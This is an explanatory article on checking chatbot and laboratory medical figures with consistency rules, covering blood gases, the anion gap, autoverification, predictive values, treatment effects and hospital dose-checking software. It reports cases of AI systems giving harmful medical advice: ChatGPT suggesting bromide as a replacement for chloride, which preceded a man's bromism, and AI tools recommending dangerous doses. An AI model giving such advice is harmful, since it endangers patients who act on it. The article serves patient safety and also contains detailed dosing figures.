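Kaufman's *Interpretation of Arterial Blood Gases (ABGs)*, a teaching page of the American Thoracic Society, gives a version of the Henderson–Hasselbalch equation without logarithms, in which the hydrogen ion concentration in nmol/L equals 24 × carbon dioxide (mmHg) ÷ bicarbonate (mmol/L). A pH of 7.40 corresponds to 40 nmol/L, 7.30 to 50 and 7.20 to 63. If a chatbot reports a pH of 7.40 with carbon dioxide of 60 mmHg and bicarbonate of 24 mmol/L, the formula gives 60 nmol/L, or a pH of about 7.22, so at least one of the three reported numbers must be wrong.

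Kaufman makes this check the first step in reading any blood gas report. Habib, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering blood gas interpretation*, suspect an error when the calculated and reported pH differ by more than 0.05. *Automatic real-time analysis and interpretation of arterial blood gas sample*, which tested software to automate the check, reports that clinicians don't routinely do it.

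Units can cause a false alarm here too. Many laboratories report carbon dioxide in kilopascals, and 40 mmHg is 5.3 kPa. Putting 5.3 into the equation gives a pH of 8.3, which nobody could survive.

The equation also reveals an error in the guide by Habib and colleagues. Their example of metabolic alkalosis, in which the blood is too alkaline, uses a bicarbonate of 12 to calculate an expected carbon dioxide of 28.4 mmHg. Those values give a pH of 7.25, which is too acidic. Habib and colleagues probably reused the 12 from their example of acidosis.

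Blood gas analysers measure pH and carbon dioxide but calculate bicarbonate with this equation, as *Correlation Between Serum and Arterial Blood Gas Bicarbonate* explains. The three numbers on a printout therefore agree automatically, and the check can catch only later mistakes, such as a chatbot misreading one of them.

An independent check needs the total carbon dioxide from an ordinary chemistry panel, which the laboratory measures separately and which is about 95% bicarbonate. In *Higher admission serum total carbon dioxide*, it averaged 0.7 mmol/L above the blood gas bicarbonate in 29 children. The difference was between −1.4 and 2.8 mmol/L in 28 of them. In the other child it was −4.7 mmol/L, and the researchers could no longer establish why. *Discrepancy between Measured Serum Total Carbon Dioxide Content and Bicarbonate Concentration* (Kim, Massie and colleagues, 2015) describes large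 differences in two successive pairs of samples from one severely ill patient. Neither the patient's very high carbon dioxide nor the analyser's algorithm explained them.

### The anion gap

Blood has no net electric charge, so its positive and negative ions must balance. Routine tests measure only some of them. The anion gap compares the main positive ion with the two main negative ones:

anion gap = sodium − (chloride + bicarbonate)

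The anion gap is 12 mmol/L when sodium is 140, chloride is 104 and bicarbonate is 24 (140 − 104 − 24). It is normally positive because the ions left out of the formula carry more negative charge than positive, mainly on the protein albumin. Habib and colleagues give a normal range of 8 to 12 mmol/L, but some laboratories use a range as low as 3 to 9. The normal gap also falls by about 2.5 mmol/L for every 10 g/L that albumin drops below normal.

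The subtraction is therefore a hard constraint on an answer that gives all four numbers, while the normal range is a reference limit, since a gap outside it can be a sign of illness. Habib and colleagues describe the case of a man whose gap was 33 because he had drunk antifreeze, which the body turns into acids that the formula leaves out.

### A chloride level that was too high to be true

A 60-year-old man came to an emergency department and said his neighbour was poisoning him. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) reports his sodium as 141 mmol/L, his chloride as 126 (normal is 98 to 108) and his bicarbonate as 36. These values give an anion gap of 141 − (126 + 36) = −21, which matches the figure in the paper.

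A gap that low is very hard to explain by unmeasured ions. Lithium can lower the gap, for example, but only a few mmol/L in the blood can be fatal. A measurement error was more likely, and the other results suggested that the chloride value was wrong. The man's blood gas showed a pH of 7.35, carbon dioxide of 64 mmHg and bicarbonate of 35. The equation gives a pH of 7.36 from the last two values, and the bicarbonate from the chemistry panel was within 1 mmol/L of the blood gas value. If the sodium value were wrong instead, the true value would have to be about 170.

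The doctors and the poison control service suspected a falsely high chloride reading. Normal levels of fats and salicylate (the substance aspirin turns into) left bromide as the most likely cause. The laboratory measured chloride with an electrode that also responds to bromide. A dedicated test found 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper reference limit. The report correctly converts this to 21 mmol/L, since a millimole of bromide weighs 80 mg.

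The bromide level of 21 and the gap of −21 match in size only by coincidence. Bromide carries the same charge as chloride, so the gap would have looked normal if the electrode had registered each bromide ion as one chloride ion. If the true gap was 10, chloride and bromide together came to 141 − 36 − 10 = 95 mmol/L, of which about 74 was chloride. The electrode showed 126, so it must have registered each bromide ion as about two and a half chloride ions. This estimate assumes that the bromide and chloride measurements came from blood taken at about the same time. If it is right, the man had too little chloride while the laboratory was reporting too much, which fits his doctors' view that he was short of chloride.

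He later explained that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he had replaced the salt with sodium bromide bought online and eaten it for three months. He became paranoid, began to hallucinate and spent three weeks in hospital, where his chloride reading and anion gap returned to normal and his psychotic symptoms improved.

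His doctors had no access to the conversation, so nobody knows exactly what advice he got from ChatGPT. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide, with a note that context mattered but no specific health warning. Arithmetic could not have flagged such advice because it contains no numbers. The impossible-looking value appeared only in his blood test three months later.

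Bromide can have an even larger effect on the reading. *Spurious Hyperchloremia and Negative Anion Gap in a Child with Refractory Epilepsy* (Chegondi and Totapally, 2016) reports a chloride of 171 and a gap of −52 in a child taking potassium bromide for seizures. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022), who describe a similar case, recommend repeating the test with a different method or instrument, because the same machine would probably give the same wrong result. If a chatbot dismisses a negative gap as "probably a lab error", the patient should still ask a doctor what caused the error.

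### How laboratories release results by rule

Large laboratories produce too many results for specialists to examine each one, so many use autoverification, in which software releases results that pass a set of rules and holds the rest for a person to review. The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), which writes guidelines for laboratories worldwide, reaffirmed *Autoverification of Medical Laboratory Results for Specific Disciplines* (Marquardt, Stang and colleagues, 2019) in June 2025.

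The simplest rules are limits on a single result. Others compare results from the same blood sample. These examples come from a Turkish hospital laboratory that Çinpolat (2026), in *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, describes:

| The software holds the results if | Reason |
| --- | --- |
| Direct bilirubin is above total bilirubin | A part can't exceed the whole |
| Albumin is above total protein | A part can't exceed the whole |
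| HDL + LDL + triglycerides/5 is above total cholesterol (all in mg/dL) | The parts exceed the whole, though the last part is an estimate |
| Potassium is above 7 mmol/L and calcium, magnesium or alkaline phosphatase is low | An additive from another blood tube may have got into the sample |
| Glucose is below 40 mg/dL and potassium above 6 mmol/L, with few burst red cells | The sample may have stood too long before testing |
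| Thyroid hormone (free T4) and the hormone that stimulates the thyroid (TSH) are both high or both low | They usually move in opposite directions |

The first two rules are hard constraints, apart from small measurement errors. The last three are reference limits, since unusual illnesses can produce the same patterns. The cholesterol rule can be circular, because many laboratories calculate LDL by subtracting the other parts from the total, but it is still useful for checking a chatbot's answer. If the answer gives a total of 200, HDL of 50 and LDL of 160, the two parts add up to 210, which is more than the total.

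Laboratories don't all use the same limits. Çinpolat's software holds results if the ratio of the liver enzymes AST and ALT is above 1. Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues (2025), in *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics of the Croatian Society*, suggest a limit of 4. Many healthy people have a ratio around 1, so Çinpolat's figure may be a misprint.

A delta check compares a result with the same patient's previous one. A common limit for the percentage change is:

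limit = 1.96 × √2 × √(measurement variation² + natural variation²)

The formula includes √2 because both results vary, and 1.96 sets the limit so that about 95% of changes in a stable patient fall within it. For creatinine, a marker of kidney function, Rimac and colleagues give a natural variation of 4.4%, and *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* (Yilmaz, Sen and colleagues, 2026) gives a measurement variation of 2.5%. These figures produce a limit of about 14%. Delta checks catch mixed-up samples best when a quantity varies little within one person but a lot between people, so creatinine is more suitable than potassium.

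### How often the flags are right

Çinpolat's software automatically released 71% of results, but only 21% of tubes had every result released. One tube usually supplies several tests, and one flagged result is enough to hold the tube. If each result independently had a 71% chance of being released, 18% of tubes with five results would have all five released.

Most delta check alerts don't reveal laboratory errors. *Delta check practices and outcomes* (Schifman, Talbert and Souers, 2017) reports 234 testing problems, such as contaminated or clotted samples, among 4,505 testing episodes with alerts at 49 laboratories, or 5.2%. Only 12 were mislabelled samples, the error that delta checks were invented to catch. Changes in the patient's body, treatments and transfusions accounted for far more alerts. *Use of Delta Checks in the Medical Laboratory* (Astles, Johnson and colleagues, 2023), the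 current CLSI guideline, also notes that several studies traced most alerts to changes in patients' conditions.

Two percentages in the abstract by Schifman and colleagues don't match their counts. The abstract attributes 1,318 episodes to treatment and gives this as 19.2%, but 1,318 of 4,505 is 29.3%. The transfusion figures, 846 and 9.9%, don't match either. The percentages for testing problems do match their counts.

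Errors among the released results are harder to measure. In a trial run described in *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*, reviewers rechecked 151 of 4,540 released specimens and found no mistakes, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of up to about 2%. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) describes a machine learning system that passed 88.14% of reports, with a false-negative rate of 0.62%.

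If a nurse draws blood close to a drip, the fluid dilutes the sample and all the blood counts fall together, then recover in the next sample. In *Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts*, Maucione, McLamb and colleagues (2026) trained models to find this pattern in a year of records from two US institutions. The models flagged about 2% of the inpatient blood counts they could assess, all of which had been reported without a warning. Of the red cell transfusions they could assess, 9% at one institution and 6% at the other were potentially unnecessary, because dilution had probably made the patient look anaemic.

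Many laboratories lack safeguards such as delta checks. *The concurrence of the current postanalytical phase management with the national recommendations* reports that 70 of 118 Croatian laboratories surveyed did not use them.

### Plausibility rules for health records

A chatbot that summarises someone's health record can also mix up people, dates or units. Rimac and colleagues recommend holding any result if the patient's age or sex is missing, and testing the software with absurd ages and sexes before using it. A reader can apply similar rules to a summary:

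- Birth comes before every test, and a sample's collection comes before its result.
- Age matches the date of birth on the day of the test.
- The upper blood pressure number is higher than the lower one.
- Body mass index equals weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres.
- An adult's height doesn't change by 20 cm between visits.
- A result such as ">1,500" is a lower bound, so the summary shouldn't turn it into exactly 1,500.

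Rules about sex need more care, because a prostate test in a woman's record may be a mix-up or may belong to a transgender woman, who can have a prostate.

Such rules also catch mistakes in publications. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* dates the bromide report to 2026 in its reference, but says that the site first covered the case when the report came out in 2025. Çinpolat writes that the laboratory validated its rules on almost 15,000 patient reports containing about 1.3 million results. That would average about 87 results per report, although the rules covered only 61 different tests. A missing zero could explain this, since 150,000 reports would average about 9 results each.

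### What a positive test means

The chance that a positive test result is right depends on the test's sensitivity (the share of people with the disease who test positive), its specificity (the share of people without the disease who test negative) and the prevalence (the share of the tested people who have the disease). A chatbot that writes "This test has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 95%, so a positive result means you almost certainly have the disease" has left out prevalence.

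If the prevalence is 1%, these are the expected results for 10,000 people:

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 99 | 495 | 594 |
| Negative | 1 | 9,405 | 9,406 |

Only 99 of the 594 people who test positive have the disease, which is 17%. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV):

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

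At a prevalence of 10% the same test has a PPV of 69%, and at 50% it has a PPV of 95%. The chatbot's claim could therefore be true for people with typical symptoms but false for people in a screening programme. If the answer doesn't specify which group it applies to, the check can't determine whether the claim is true.

A second positive test would raise the 17% to 80% if its errors were independent of the first test's, but often they aren't. For the man with bromide in his blood, measuring chloride ten times on the same type of electrode would not have corrected the error caused by the bromide.

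When an error is rare, most of the alarms from even a good test can be false. *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors* puts the rate of blood samples labelled with another patient's name at about 1 in 1,000, and describes this as an underestimate. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad cite a study of software for detecting such samples in which the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that were correct, ranged from 1% to 75%, depending on how readily the software raised an alarm. Most of a consistency checker's flags can likewise be false if the errors it looks for are rare.

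When a study gives several accuracy figures, a reader can try to reconstruct the counts behind them. Maucione and colleagues at the University of Utah tested their model on 1,000 sets of blood counts and reported a sensitivity of 0.40, a specificity of 0.995, a PPV of 0.808 and a negative predictive value (the share of negative results that are right) of 0.967. All four figures fit 21 true alarms, 5 false alarms, 32 missed cases and 942 correct negatives. If no whole numbers had fit, at least one figure would have been wrong.

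Overall accuracy, the share of all results that are right, is an average of sensitivity and specificity weighted by prevalence, so it must lie between them. A test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% can't be 95% accurate in the same people. A test can also be highly accurate and still miss every case. If 1% of people have a disease, a test that always comes back negative is 99% accurate.

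Sensitivity and specificity can change with the population too. When Maucione and colleagues applied the same model to patients who had received a transfusion after the blood count, its sensitivity rose from 40% to 71% and its specificity fell from 99.5% to 92%. An answer that combines the 71% sensitivity with the 99.5% specificity would describe a test that performs better than the model did in either group.

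### How much a treatment helps

Suppose 4% of untreated people have a heart attack within five years, compared with 3% of treated people. Three common ways of describing the benefit follow from these two numbers:

- **Absolute risk reduction:** 4% − 3% = 1 percentage point.
- **Relative risk:** 3% ÷ 4% = 0.75, so the risk is a quarter lower.
- **Number needed to treat:** 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100, so doctors must treat 100 people for five years to prevent one heart attack.

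The relative reduction alone doesn't show how much a patient could benefit. Falls from 40% to 30% and from 0.4% to 0.3% are both reductions of a quarter, but the number needed to treat is 10 for the first and 1,000 for the second. If a chatbot says that a drug "cuts your 4% risk by a quarter, so one in ten patients avoids a heart attack", the two figures are inconsistent, because a quarter of 4% is 1%, or one patient in 100.

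Two numbers can be enough to catch an impossible claim. No treatment can prevent more heart attacks than would have happened without it, so the number needed to treat can't be lower than 1 divided by the untreated risk. If the untreated risk is 4%, a perfect drug would have a number needed to treat of 25, so a claim of 15 is impossible.

"Lowers the risk by 1%" is ambiguous. It could mean that the risk falls from 4% to 3%, or that it falls by 1% of its original value, from 4% to 3.96%. The number needed to treat is 100 in the first case and 2,500 in the second. Studies often report odds ratios, which compare the odds of an event in two groups. The odds are the number of people who have the event divided by the number who don't. A fall from 4% to 3% gives an odds ratio of 0.74, close to the relative risk of 0.75. A fall from 40% to 30% has the same relative risk, but its odds ratio is 0.64.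 A chatbot that reports this as "a 36% lower risk" overstates the benefit, because the risk is 25% lower.

All these relations require the same population, time span and outcome. If the heart attacks are spread evenly over the five years, a five-year number needed to treat of 100 becomes about 500 for one year, so both figures can be right for the same drug. A relative reduction from a trial in people who have already had a heart attack may not apply to healthy people, whose untreated risk is usually much lower. The outcome can also change unnoticed. A drug that prevents a quarter of heart attacks might prevent far fewer deaths, because many heart attacks aren't fatal and people die of other causes. If an answer combines the relative reduction in heart attacks with the untreated risk of death, the resulting number needed to treat can be arithmetically correct but not match the drug's effect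 on either outcome.

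## Checking doses the way hospitals do

A dangerous dose can satisfy every relation described so far. Suppose someone takes ten of the 500 mg tablets from the first section instead of one. If clearance stays constant, the peak concentration and the AUC become ten times as high, and the relations still hold. The equations don't describe what the drug does to the body, so they can't be used to tell whether the new peak of 69 mg per litre is harmless or fatal.

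The arithmetic in "Take 10 mg of methotrexate once a day, 70 mg a week" is also correct. But people with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate once a *week*, and patients who took it daily by mistake have died. Some cancer treatments include daily doses of the same drug, so a useful reference limit has to depend on the disease as well as the drug.

Hospitals apply such limits with clinical decision support, software that checks each prescription as a doctor enters it into the computer.

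### An order's path to the patient

Suppose an 82-year-old woman who weighs 50 kg has a blood clot in her leg. Her doctor orders 1 mg/kg, or 50 mg, of enoxaparin every 12 hours. Enoxaparin is an injected anticoagulant (a drug that hinders clotting) that many patients also use at home. The arithmetic is right, and this is the usual dose for a clot.

The software first compares the drug with the patient's recorded allergies. A person with a heparin allergy shouldn't get enoxaparin, which is a form of heparin, but a search for the word "heparin" wouldn't match "enoxaparin". The database therefore has to link each drug to its ingredients, and each ingredient to its chemical family.

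Next comes the dose range for a patient of this age, weight and kidney function. The software can estimate how well the kidneys filter from the creatinine level in the blood. The Cockcroft–Gault formula, which many drug labels rely on, is:

filtration (mL/min) = (140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × creatinine in mg/dL), times 0.85 for women

The woman's creatinine is 1.4 mg/dL, which isn't far above the usual range:

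- (140 − 82) × 50 = 2,900
- 2,900 ÷ (72 × 1.4) = 28.8
- 28.8 × 0.85 = 24 mL/min

The US label reduces enoxaparin to 1 mg/kg once a day when creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min, so the doctor has ordered twice the labelled dose. If the woman's weight were missing and the software assumed 70 kg, the formula would give 34 mL/min and the software would not warn about her kidney function.

The software also checks her other medicines. If she already takes apixaban, another anticoagulant, the new order duplicates her treatment, and the two together could cause serious bleeding even if each dose is normal. Ibuprofen also makes bleeding more likely, so it should trigger an interaction warning even though it isn't an anticoagulant.

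When a check fails, the software can show a soft warning, which lets the doctor continue, often after giving a reason, or impose a hard stop, which blocks the order. Soft warnings suit most reference limits because these have legitimate exceptions. A hard stop makes sense when there is no good reason to proceed. For example, the cancer drug vincristine should never be injected into the fluid around the spinal cord, because this is usually fatal.

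A pharmacist then reviews the order and can ask whether the patient needs the drug at all. If a pump will deliver the drug, it may provide another check, since many hospital pumps store a range of acceptable rates for each drug. Such a limit could stop the tenfold meropenem error described earlier, but only if the nurse selects the right drug and enters the girl's correct weight.

### How many dangerous orders the software catches

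The Leapfrog Group, a US organisation that grades hospitals on safety, tests these systems with simulated orders. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A hospital enters 10 to 14 fictitious patients into its working record system, with their ages, weights, allergies, diagnoses and laboratory values. Its prescribers then enter a set of unsafe orders for these patients and write down any warnings they receive. The score is the share of those orders that produced a correct warning. Each hospital gets a slightly different test, which makes it harder to prepare for particular questions.

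Under the standard in Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026), hospital staff must enter at least 85% of inpatient medication orders by computer, and the system must warn about at least 60% of the common, serious prescribing errors in a test. A hospital can therefore meet the standard with software that misses up to 40% of those errors.

Results have improved a lot. In 2015, systems at 1,750 hospitals missed 39% of potentially harmful orders and 13% of potentially fatal ones, Healthcare Dive reported. The share of hospitals that met the standard rose from 66% in 2018 to 90% in 2025, according to Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide*. Becker's Hospital Review's *Study finds high variance of errors in pediatric CPOE systems* describes an older study of 41 children's hospitals, whose systems caught 62% of test errors overall,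 with individual hospitals ranging from 23% to 91%.

Co and colleagues studied how much of the gap comes from the software and how much from the way hospitals set it up. Most hospitals buy their rules from a company that maintains a drug database. The researchers ran the Leapfrog test on one such product, Medi-Span, with every possible alert switched on, then compared the results with those of hospitals that used it in 2018.

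| Type of check | Medi-Span, all alerts on | Hospital average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allergy | 100% | 96.6% |
| Route (mouth, vein and so on) | 50% | 95.3% |
| Single dose | 100% | 80.6% |
| Daily dose | 100% | 80.4% |
| Drug interaction | 100% | 78.0% |
| Duplicate treatment | 100% | 75.0% |
| Patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| **Overall** | **94%** | **65.7%** |

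Individual hospitals scored between 24.2% and 100% overall. The choice of record software explained only about 0.1% of the variation, and Co and colleagues attribute the differences to local settings. The spread was similar on the 2024 test. Scores ranged from 69% to 93% among 17 hospitals in one healthcare group and from 26% to 89% among 16 in another, although the hospitals shared the same record and drug database vendors.

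The hospitals did worst on the two checks that depend on the patient's diagnosis and age. The age check covers only drugs that are risky for older people. Sometimes the patient's record lacks the facts a check needs. For example, Medi-Span can warn about drugs that harm a fetus, but most hospitals struggle to keep pregnancy status up to date, so the warning may never appear. The doctor then sees no difference between this and a pass, although the correct result is "unresolved".

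The test is also limited because hospitals run it themselves and it measures warnings about imaginary patients, not harm to real ones. In Becker's Hospital Review's *What's driving hospitals' medication safety advances?*, Leah Binder, who heads Leapfrog, expressed hope that better warnings reduce harm. There is some evidence that they do. Co and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a 43% reduction in preventable harm from drugs for every 5% increase in the test score. But that figure can't hold over a wide range, because it would imply that warnings alone prevent an implausible amount of harm. If it applied to each five-point step from the hospital average of 65.7% to Medi-Span's 94%, switching on all the alerts would prevent about 96% of the remaining harm, including harm from mistakes that the test doesn't cover.

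### Why hospitals switch warnings off

As Co and colleagues describe it, the Leapfrog score counts the unsafe orders that produce a warning, but not the safe orders that also produce one. Switching on every alert could raise a score of 65.7%, but the score would not reflect any unnecessary warnings this added.

Suppose 10 of every 1,000 orders are dangerous, and the software warns about 8 of those and 192 safe ones. It catches 80% of the dangerous orders, but only 4% of its 200 warnings are right. Doctors who see mostly false warnings tend to stop reading them, a problem known as alert fatigue.

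Clinicians override most drug warnings, often correctly. A patient may have taken two interacting drugs together for years under supervision, or the "allergy" in the record may be nausea after codeine. The override rate alone therefore can't show whether doctors are using the warnings well. If they override 90% of the 200 warnings, every override could be correct, because 192 of the warnings are false and only 180 are overridden. But if doctors are dismissing warnings without reading them, they would also override about 7 of the 8 correct ones, and the system would prevent about 8% of the dangerous orders instead of 80%. Someone has to review individual cases to find out which is happening.

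Hospitals reduce the number of warnings by changing the settings. They can hide interactions below a chosen severity, switch off duplicate warnings for some drug classes, or warn about a dose only when it exceeds the recommended dose by a certain percentage. Each change can also hide a real error. With a 25% margin on a maximum of 4 grams of paracetamol a day, an order for 4.8 grams a day would produce no warning.

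Other changes don't require this trade-off. Co and colleagues cite research in which clinicians accepted more warnings when the warnings took account of the particular patient. They also say that many hospitals now remove dangerous choices from the ordering screen, so no warning is needed, and that this is already reducing alert fatigue. For vincristine, prescribers at these hospitals can select only an injection or infusion into a vein. Removing such choices may also help explain why hospitals did so much better than Medi-Span on routes, the one category where the product fell short.

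### Flagging unusual prescriptions

Rules catch only the errors that somebody thought of. Software from the company MedAware uses outlier detection instead. It learns from past prescriptions which patients usually get a drug and at what doses, then flags any order that differs sharply from that pattern.

Comparing a drug with the patient's conditions can reveal a mix-up between drugs with similar names, even if no one has written a rule for that particular mix-up. If a doctor picks a diabetes drug from a list by accident, the dose may be normal for that drug, so the order passes a dose-range check. The comparison can still flag the order because nearly everyone who takes the drug has diabetes, high blood sugar or a related condition, and this patient has none of them.

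However, unusual prescriptions aren't always wrong. A patient with a rare disease may need a rare treatment, and a specialist clinic may routinely use doses that would look extreme at a general hospital. The program can also miss a common mistake, which is harder to notice than a false alarm. If doctors at a hospital regularly forget to reduce a drug's dose for people with poor kidney function, the program learns that the full dose is normal.

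False flags are a problem here too, because errors are rare. If 1 order in 1,000 contains an error, a detector that catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 1% of correct orders raises about 11 false flags for every true one.

A program that checks a chatbot's answers could use the same method, but it would have less to compare. A hospital order comes with a patient record, while an answer may contain only a drug and a dose. Different drugs also often have the same dose, so a dose that belongs to the wrong drug may look ordinary. The 1,848 doses from US drug labels in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) included only 449 different values.

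### The right drug in the wrong formulation

In *Slow Down*, Amato and Schiff (2018) discuss a death to which the ordering system probably contributed. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) published the case on its patient safety website.

A 65-year-old man with heart failure and an irregular heartbeat went into hospital. At home he took 300 mg of metoprolol succinate, an extended-release form of a drug that slows the heart. The doctor who admitted him meant to restart it but ordered 300 mg of metoprolol *tartrate*, the immediate-release form, and the patient received it as a single dose. His blood pressure fell, the electrical signals in his heart became blocked, and he died that night after a cardiac arrest. The hospital's review concluded that the wrong order had probably contributed to his death.

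The ordering screen listed "Metoprolol Tab" first, which the system defined as metoprolol tartrate. The extended-release form appeared as "Metoprolol \*Do Not Crush\* SA". "SA" stood for "sustained action", but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean "short acting".

Many of the checks in this section would have passed the order. The patient was supposed to get metoprolol, and 300 mg was his usual daily amount. The US label for metoprolol tartrate allows up to 450 mg a day for high blood pressure, so a limit on the daily total would not have caught the error. The danger came from taking it all at once. Immediate-release metoprolol reaches peak levels 2 to 4 times as high as the extended-release form, so doctors normally divide the daily amount into 2 to 4 doses when they switch a patient to it. For this man, that would have meant 75 to 150 mg at a time, so a limit on the single dose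 could have caught the error.

A consistency check might have caught it too. The doctor's notes said the plan was to give extended-release metoprolol, but the order was for a product that isn't extended-release. A program could find that conflict without any data on safe doses, as long as it had the notes, the order, and information on which products are extended-release.

Amato and Schiff cite two studies in which this kind of mistake, ordering the wrong formulation of an oral drug, was among the most frequent errors linked to computer ordering. They recommend clearer names, and software that uses the dose, frequency and reason for treatment to detect the wrong formulation. An outlier detector would probably have flagged the order as well, because a single 300 mg dose of immediate-release metoprolol is very unusual.

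If a chatbot writes "metoprolol 300 mg once a day," a reader can't check the dose without knowing the formulation, which the name "metoprolol" alone doesn't identify.

### Dose errors in medical AI

AI tools built for doctors also make dosing mistakes. OpenEvidence did best in the antibiotic test described earlier, but UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study in which it recommended a dangerously high dose of a heart medication. The researchers, Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, also found that it answered a question about managing a miscarriage by summarizing research that didn't apply.

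These two errors need different safeguards. A maximum dose from an official label could flag the first, even if all the arithmetic in the answer was correct. It couldn't flag the second, which was about whether the studies concerned the right patients or treatment. Bergsbaken advises using AI tools alongside other resources. That matters because so many physicians use them. OpenEvidence says almost two-thirds of US physicians actively use its tool.

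Doximity, a company that sells AI tools to clinicians, reported in October 2026 that general-purpose models often get doses wrong and that its own dose-checking tool did better. Hughes (2026), in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*, describes the announcement as part of the company's effort to stand out from larger rivals. A comparison by someone who doesn't sell a competing tool would be more convincing.

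A dose can also be right for a drug the patient shouldn't be taking. In the autumn of 2023, researchers asked four language models to write complete drug regimens for seven invented intensive care patients (*Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, 2025). Seven specialist pharmacists reviewed each regimen without knowing which model had written it. The models are long out of date, but the kinds of error they made are still informative.

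GPT-4 did best. Across its seven regimens, the typical pharmacist found one outright error, seven drugs that the patient had no reason to take, and 19 that could be improved, for example by choosing a simpler schedule or a drug with fewer side effects. Dose limits might catch the outright error but would miss most of the other problems, because an unnecessary drug can still be prescribed at a dose within its normal range.

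The pharmacists also disagreed about what was dangerous. The abstract reports life-threatening recommendations in 16.3% to 57.1% of regimens, depending on the model, but these are percentages of 49 reviews (seven pharmacists each reviewed regimens for seven patients). For GPT-4, pharmacists reported a life-threatening recommendation in 8 of the 49 reviews, all of the same three regimens. Those three regimens had 21 reviews in total, and in the other 13 the pharmacist reported nothing life-threatening. Counted by regimen, GPT-4's figure is three out of seven, or 43%. For GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, every regimen had at least one pharmacist who saw a life-threatening recommendation in it.

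This makes it harder to measure the accuracy of any automatic checker. If one of seven pharmacists considers a recommendation life-threatening, a program that flags it could be raising a false alarm or catching a danger the other six missed.

### Language models as prescription checkers

A language model can also do the checking. The simplest way is to give it a prescription and ask whether anything is wrong, but its answer may contain the same kind of invented fact the check is meant to find. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a narrower task.

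The PharmGraph-Auditor system first uses a language model to break the review into small tasks, such as checking one drug's dose or looking for one kind of allergy. A conventional program then looks up the relevant facts in a database. The database stores numerical limits in tables, and links between drugs, ingredients and allergies in a network that the program can follow from one item to the next. Every fact comes with the text it was taken from. A language model uses this evidence to write the final report, which also lists any missing patient information.

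For the woman with the clot, the program would first look for a rule that fits her exact age and kidney function. If it found none, it would try a more general rule, such as one for any kidney impairment, and then use the standard adult dose. This means that if nobody had entered the kidney rule for enoxaparin, the program would compare her order with the standard dose and find nothing wrong. If the report showed which rule the program used, the pharmacist could notice that the kidney rule was missing.

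Zhu and colleagues tested the system on real inpatient prescriptions annotated by clinical experts. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed errors and false flags, was 13.4% better than traditional rule-based software's. It also found more of the errors than human experts did. This is encouraging evidence for combining the two methods, but it doesn't show how the system would perform on a chatbot's answers, which often lack the patient details found in hospital prescriptions.

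The database needs checking too. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning* first collected label doses with a program that searched for word patterns. The program sometimes recorded a usual maintenance dose as the maximum, or an adult dose as a child's. The second mistake could be dangerous in a dose checker. If the adult limit of 1,000 mg of paracetamol ended up in the children's table, the checker would accept that dose for a 12 kg boy. That is 83 mg/kg, more than five times the usual maximum single dose of 15 mg/kg.

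The researchers therefore asked a leading language model four separate questions about each number: whether it was a dose of this drug, whether it was the complete dose, what kind of dose it was (a maximum, for example), and which patients it was for. Someone who looks up a limit by hand can ask the same questions before comparing it with a chatbot's answer.

### What a reader can check without a hospital

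In its instructions for the 2025 test, Leapfrog Group calls warnings about excessive doses and wrong routes "medication-specific" because they can appear for any patient. A reader with the official label can make many of these checks at home. Other checks depend on facts about the patient, some of which are only in medical records.

| Check | What the reader needs |
| --- | --- |
| Right product and formulation | The full name on the package, including words such as "extended-release" |
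| Single dose, interval and daily maximum | The official label or leaflet for that product |
| Duplicate ingredients | The active ingredients of everything the person takes |
| Dose for a child | The child's current weight and age, and the children's section of the label |
| Allergies and interactions | A complete list of allergies and medicines, preferably reviewed by a pharmacist |
| Kidney or liver adjustment | Recent test results, and a pharmacist or doctor to interpret them |
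| Whether the drug suits the disease | The diagnosis and medical history |

Patients know some of these facts better than hospital staff do. A woman usually knows that she is pregnant before it appears in her record, and only the patient may know about a herbal remedy or borrowed painkillers. Patients are less likely to know their kidney function, which can decline without symptoms.

Duplicate ingredients are easy to miss because each chatbot answer can be correct on its own. Suppose one answer allows 1,000 mg of paracetamol four times a day for back pain, and another suggests a cold remedy four times a day without mentioning that each dose contains 500 mg of paracetamol. Together they total 6,000 mg a day, when the usual adult maximum is 4,000 mg. To catch this, the reader has to add up each ingredient across all the products, whatever their brand names.

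A dose check also has to cover any 24-hour period, not just each calendar day. Under the Extra Strength Tylenol limits from earlier, someone who takes 1,000 mg at 8:00, 14:00 and 20:00 has waited long enough for another dose at 2:00, but that dose would exceed the 24-hour maximum of 3,000 mg. The next one has to wait until 8:00.

Asking a second chatbot about a dose is a poor substitute for checking the label. The models that Kousar and colleagues tested answered only 44.8% to 62.2% of the paracetamol and ibuprofen questions correctly, even though the rules on both drugs' labels are short and public.

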